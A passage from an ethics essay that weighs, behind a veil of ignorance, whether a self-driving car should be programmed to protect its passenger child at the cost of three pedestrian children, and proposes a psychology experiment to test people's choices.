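Perhaps it is worse to lose a child whom your own car sacrificed. Let each death count as 1, let the ordinary grief it causes count as $g$, and let the added horror of having bought the car count as $h$. The protective rule costs $3(1 + g)$ per crash and the other rule costs $1 + g + h$. The protective rule is better only if

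$$h > 2(1 + g)$$

The added horror would have to be worse than two more deaths and the grief they cause. That is very hard to believe, especially since the parents of the three pedestrians would also be horrified that a stranger's car chose to hit their children.

So the defender needs to show that being able to protect one's own has value apart from how safe anyone ends up. This idea has some plausibility. Suppose the state could reduce every child's yearly risk of death by 1 in 5,000 by raising children in supervised homes. Most people behind a veil would surely refuse, even though they might be one of the children who die as a result. They would think a life in which parents look after their own children is worth some extra risk.

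It is much less clear that a crash program gives parents anything like this. Parents raise a child through thousands of their own actions, whereas the program will probably never act, and if it does, it will act for a fraction of a second while the parent does nothing. Parents who can't have a protective program can still fit a child seat, drive less on icy days and teach their children to cross the road. Nearly all of these precautions protect the child without endangering anyone else.

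The best reply is that the protective rule also has value outside the crash. A mother who knows that her car would kill her son to save strangers has to buckle him in every morning, and a million people might share her unease even though the dilemma arises in only 100 crashes a year. The defender's case is stronger still if such crashes are rarer. With one a year instead of 100, the protective rule adds only 2 in a million to everyone's risk.

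But in that case the unease is mostly a mistake, because the chance that her car will ever sacrifice her son is tiny. She also has reason to be uneasy when he walks to school past cars that would kill three children to save one passenger. In this city, he is three times as likely to die in such a crash under the protective rule. A chooser behind the veil has to count both fears, and her fear in the car seems unlikely to outweigh her fear when he walks plus the additional deaths.

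Partiality is easier to justify behind a veil of ignorance when fewer people die because of it. People behind the veil might well agree not to punish a father who swerves by reflex to save his daughter, because the threat of prison would hardly change what he does. They might also accept a car programmed to protect its passenger when only one pedestrian is in danger. One person dies either way, so for people who ride as often as they walk, even a small value in protecting one's own could be reason enough to accept the program. But people who never ride would be worse off than if the car chose at random, and someone behind the veil might turn out to be one of them.

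Psychologists could test this fairly easily. They could tell participants that they are equally likely to be the parent of the passenger or of one of the pedestrians, then ask them to choose between always minimising deaths, always protecting the passenger, and protecting the passenger only when the numbers are equal.
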